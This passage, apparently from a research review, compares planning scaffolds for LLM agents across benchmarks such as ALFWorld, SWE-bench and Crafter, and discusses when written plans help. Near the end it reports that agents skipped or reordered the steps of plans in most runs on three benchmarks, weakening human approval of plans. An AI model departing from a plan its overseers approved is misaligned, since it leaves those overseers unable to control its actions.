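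Part of the 92% also comes from trying more than once, since search tried an average of 3.3 plans per ALFWorld task. To measure the effect of extra attempts, the researchers ran the plain loop three times on each task and had the same judge choose one of the runs.

| ALFWorld | One plain run | Three plain runs, judge chooses | At least one of three plain runs succeeds | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
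| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

For DeepSeek, repetition explains at most a third of the gain over one plain run, even if the judge always chose correctly. For Qwen, repetition could explain most of the gain. Rival plans probably helped DeepSeek because they are designed to differ. One plan might send the agent to look for a tomato in the fridge and another on the counter, whereas an agent in a plain loop may look in the same wrong place three times.

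DeepSeek also reached 84% on ALFWorld with hierarchical plans, which don't restart the task, so some of the benefit doesn't come from repeated attempts. But hierarchical runs generally used more tokens and model calls than plain ones, and the study doesn't include a plain loop with the same token and call budget.

On SWE-bench, hierarchical plans scored 8.2 points higher than DeepSeek with a plan in its prompt. That plan had lowered DeepSeek's score from 38.4% to 36.0%, so 2.4 points of the gain only make up for the harm it did. Three plain runs and a judge reached 41.0%, about three points below hierarchical plans. Search did no better than the repeated plain runs on this benchmark.

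It isn't clear that following the plan produced the gains either. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed every step of its sequential plans but solved 63% of the tasks. With hierarchical plans, it solved 84%, even though it completed all the steps in only 37% of the plans. The programs that enforce plans also change how the agent works, for example by giving each worker a narrower job, and this may matter more than whether the agent completes the plan.

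Better-looking plans did not lead to more success either. A judge model gave DeepSeek's plans for the plain loop an average score of 2.84 out of 3, as high as for any kind of enforced plan, but the agent solved 48% of the tasks. With search plans, which averaged 2.53, it solved 92%. Within each kind of plan, the correlation between score and success was at most 0.18.

Models were poor at choosing the right kind of planning for a task. When the researchers shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, without changing how often it picked each kind, success didn't fall reliably on any benchmark. Letting the models reason longer before choosing didn't consistently help. Showing them examples of tasks paired with suitable kinds of planning usually helped, with gains of up to 16 points.

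Choosing a kind of planning for each task may gain little. If someone could have picked the kind that worked for each ALFWorld task, DeepSeek would have solved 95.3% of them. Three runs of search would have done slightly better, with at least one success on 97.8%. A developer would therefore do better to find one arrangement that suits the job than to make the agent choose for each task.

### Plans that people write

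Many coding agents start with a plan from their developers. In SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for fixing software, the plan is to find the relevant files, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) removed or altered this plan and ran the agent with four models on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

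All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and the coding model Devstral-small, which both largely followed the same routine without instructions. It was larger for DeepSeek-V3 and especially DeepSeek-R1, which tended to go straight from reading files to patching them. The written plan seems to have helped most when the model hadn't already learned a similar one in training.

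A poor plan could be worse than no plan. When Liu and colleagues removed only the instruction to reproduce the bug from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less often than they did with no plan, and their success fell noticeably. An incomplete plan can evidently lead an agent to skip a step it would otherwise have taken. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse, but it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, so its result is weak evidence about planning.

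Even good advice sometimes hurt performance. A few tasks were consistently solvable only without the plan. With the plan, the model followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, wrote a faulty test, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to run existing tests at the start also hurt its performance, probably because their long output distracted it from the bug.

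Repeating the plan every five steps was a simple change that raised success for every model. According to Liu and colleagues, it helped because agents lose sight of the original instructions as the record grows. A to-do list that the agent keeps rewriting is meant to prevent the same problem.

### Stronger models and full planning scaffolds

The models in these studies were much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Evidence about stronger models comes mostly from evaluators, who compare scaffolds because a weak scaffold would make a model look less capable than it is.

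*Deep Agent*, a guide to evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a scaffold that adds a to-do list, sub-agents, a notes file and a detailed prompt to a plain loop. The institute saw no difference in performance among the plain loop, this scaffold and Claude Code on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, or Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. It recommends the scaffold only for long tasks, and even then advises developers to compare it with a plain loop.

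The guide doesn't give scores or name the models, so a small difference might have gone unnoticed. The institute also describes both benchmarks as short, though difficult. It believes plain loops lose track of longer tasks, but the guide includes no experiment to support this.

On longer tasks, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 nor OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 outperformed METR's usual scaffolds. One of those scaffolds is a plain loop, while another, Triframe, consults an adviser sub-agent before every action. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a planning step, but it counts against the idea that commercial coding agents can finish long tasks because of their elaborate scaffolds.

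These results fit Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 chose experiments about equally well whether it worked alone or directed a separate coding agent. A model that already plans in its reasoning has less to gain from a separate tool for writing the plan down, so the results don't imply that planning is unimportant for strong models.

### How often to plan

An agent can also plan too often. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often Llama-3.3-70B wrote a new plan. In different runs, the agent planned before every action, every two, four or eight actions, at longer intervals, or never. They tested it in a network where it could see only nearby points and in Crafter, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive.

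In both settings, the agent did best when it planned at intermediate frequencies. Planning before every action used the most tokens and led to worse results. On the network, it also led to the most backtracking, apparently because a new plan often undid what the previous one had begun. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same general pattern.

Paglieri and colleagues express the choice as a comparison of benefit and cost. A new plan is worth writing when

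E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

where V is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows a plan. C_tokens and C_latency are the costs of the extra text and the delay. C_noise is the harm from changing course, which they model as

C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale from 0 to 1, and k sets the size of the effect. On this account, frequent planning does most damage to agents that plan badly. The formula is a way of thinking about the problem and not something the researchers measured, but it suggests that a stronger planner could afford to replan more often.

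Telling the model to plan "only when necessary" didn't work, because it usually planned either always or never. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 recorded games. One version learned from the plans and actions, and another from the same actions with the plans removed. The version that saw plans learned faster and stayed ahead after further training by trial and error. When models were trained by trial and error alone, without the recorded examples, one encouraged to plan did worse than one that only acted.

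The trained model slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter one in Crafter while writing 85% fewer tokens. When the researchers increased the penalty for each plan, it planned less without losing much performance. Some of the planning seems to have moved from the written text into the model, as with the coding models that followed a standard routine unprompted.

### One full plan or one step at a time

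If planning before every action is wasteful, an agent might instead write one complete plan and change it only when something fails. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with choosing one tool call at a time. The tasks were questions requiring several lookups, such as whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company. A full plan for this question would be to look up Google and Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare its number of employees with Google's.

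Four models answered questions from five datasets. Full planning and step-by-step agents differed in accuracy by 3.2 percentage points or less in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and full planning typically used a half to a third as many tokens. A step-by-step agent has to process the tool descriptions and the growing record of earlier steps again before every call, so full planning saved the most tokens when there were many tools to describe.

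There were exceptions in both directions. Gemini 3 Flash was 15 and 17 points less accurate on two of the datasets when it worked step by step than when it planned ahead, mainly because it got stuck. On one dataset, it repeated an identical tool call in 29% of questions when working step by step, compared with 2% when planning ahead. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan after a failure prompts a model to reconsider its approach. Qwen3, however, was 10 points more accurate step by step on questions that involved searching Wikipedia.

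Full plans held up about as well as step-by-step choice even when the researchers made the tools less forgiving. The tasks were still orderly, though, because the question never changed and a lookup could not break anything. *The Horizon Gap* argues that the best style of planning depends on how uncertain the environment is, and that full plans suit predictable work, but it notes that nobody has yet tested this cleanly. Otani and colleagues also expect step-by-step choice to remain better for exploration, where the agent must learn something before it can plan the rest.

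### When a written plan pays

Task length is the clearest guide to whether an explicit planning step helps. In the experiments by Oota and colleagues, the scaffolds performed similarly on short tasks, and the advantage of enforced plans grew as tasks got longer. Agents are also least likely to follow long plans, so a plan written once at the start of a long job is of limited use unless the scaffold repeats, tracks or enforces it.

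Weaker models seem to gain more from explicit planning. On SWE-bench, enforced hierarchical plans added 16 points to Gemma's score and 15 to Qwen's, but only 6 to that of DeepSeek, initially the strongest of the three. On ALFWorld, however, DeepSeek gained more than Qwen. The UK institute saw no difference between scaffolds, possibly because the models were capable, the tasks were short, or both.

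Whether a plan is worthwhile also depends on the cost of a failure. A plan that costs an extra dollar and raises the chance of success by two percentage points pays for itself only if a failure costs more than $50. A failed change to a company's payment system could easily cost that much, but a failed lookup that the agent can repeat rarely would. Search was the best kind of plan in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but it needs a way to start again after each attempt. Software developers can often provide this by copying the code, but an agent can't unsend an email to try a different plan.

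Where mistakes are hard to undo, a written plan also lets a person approve the steps before the agent acts. Approving the plan offers limited protection if the agent may skip or reorder the steps, as it did in most runs on three of the four benchmarks. For a step such as deleting customer records, it would be safer for the scaffold to block the action until someone approves that particular call.

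A written plan can also give an agent knowledge it lacks. None of the agents that Paglieri and colleagues trained finished Crafter alone, but the one trained to write and follow plans collected diamonds and finished the game when a person wrote its plans. The person could see the game and write new instructions as it changed, which is more help than a single plan at the start. Still, the agent could follow a route to the diamonds that it hadn't found on its own.
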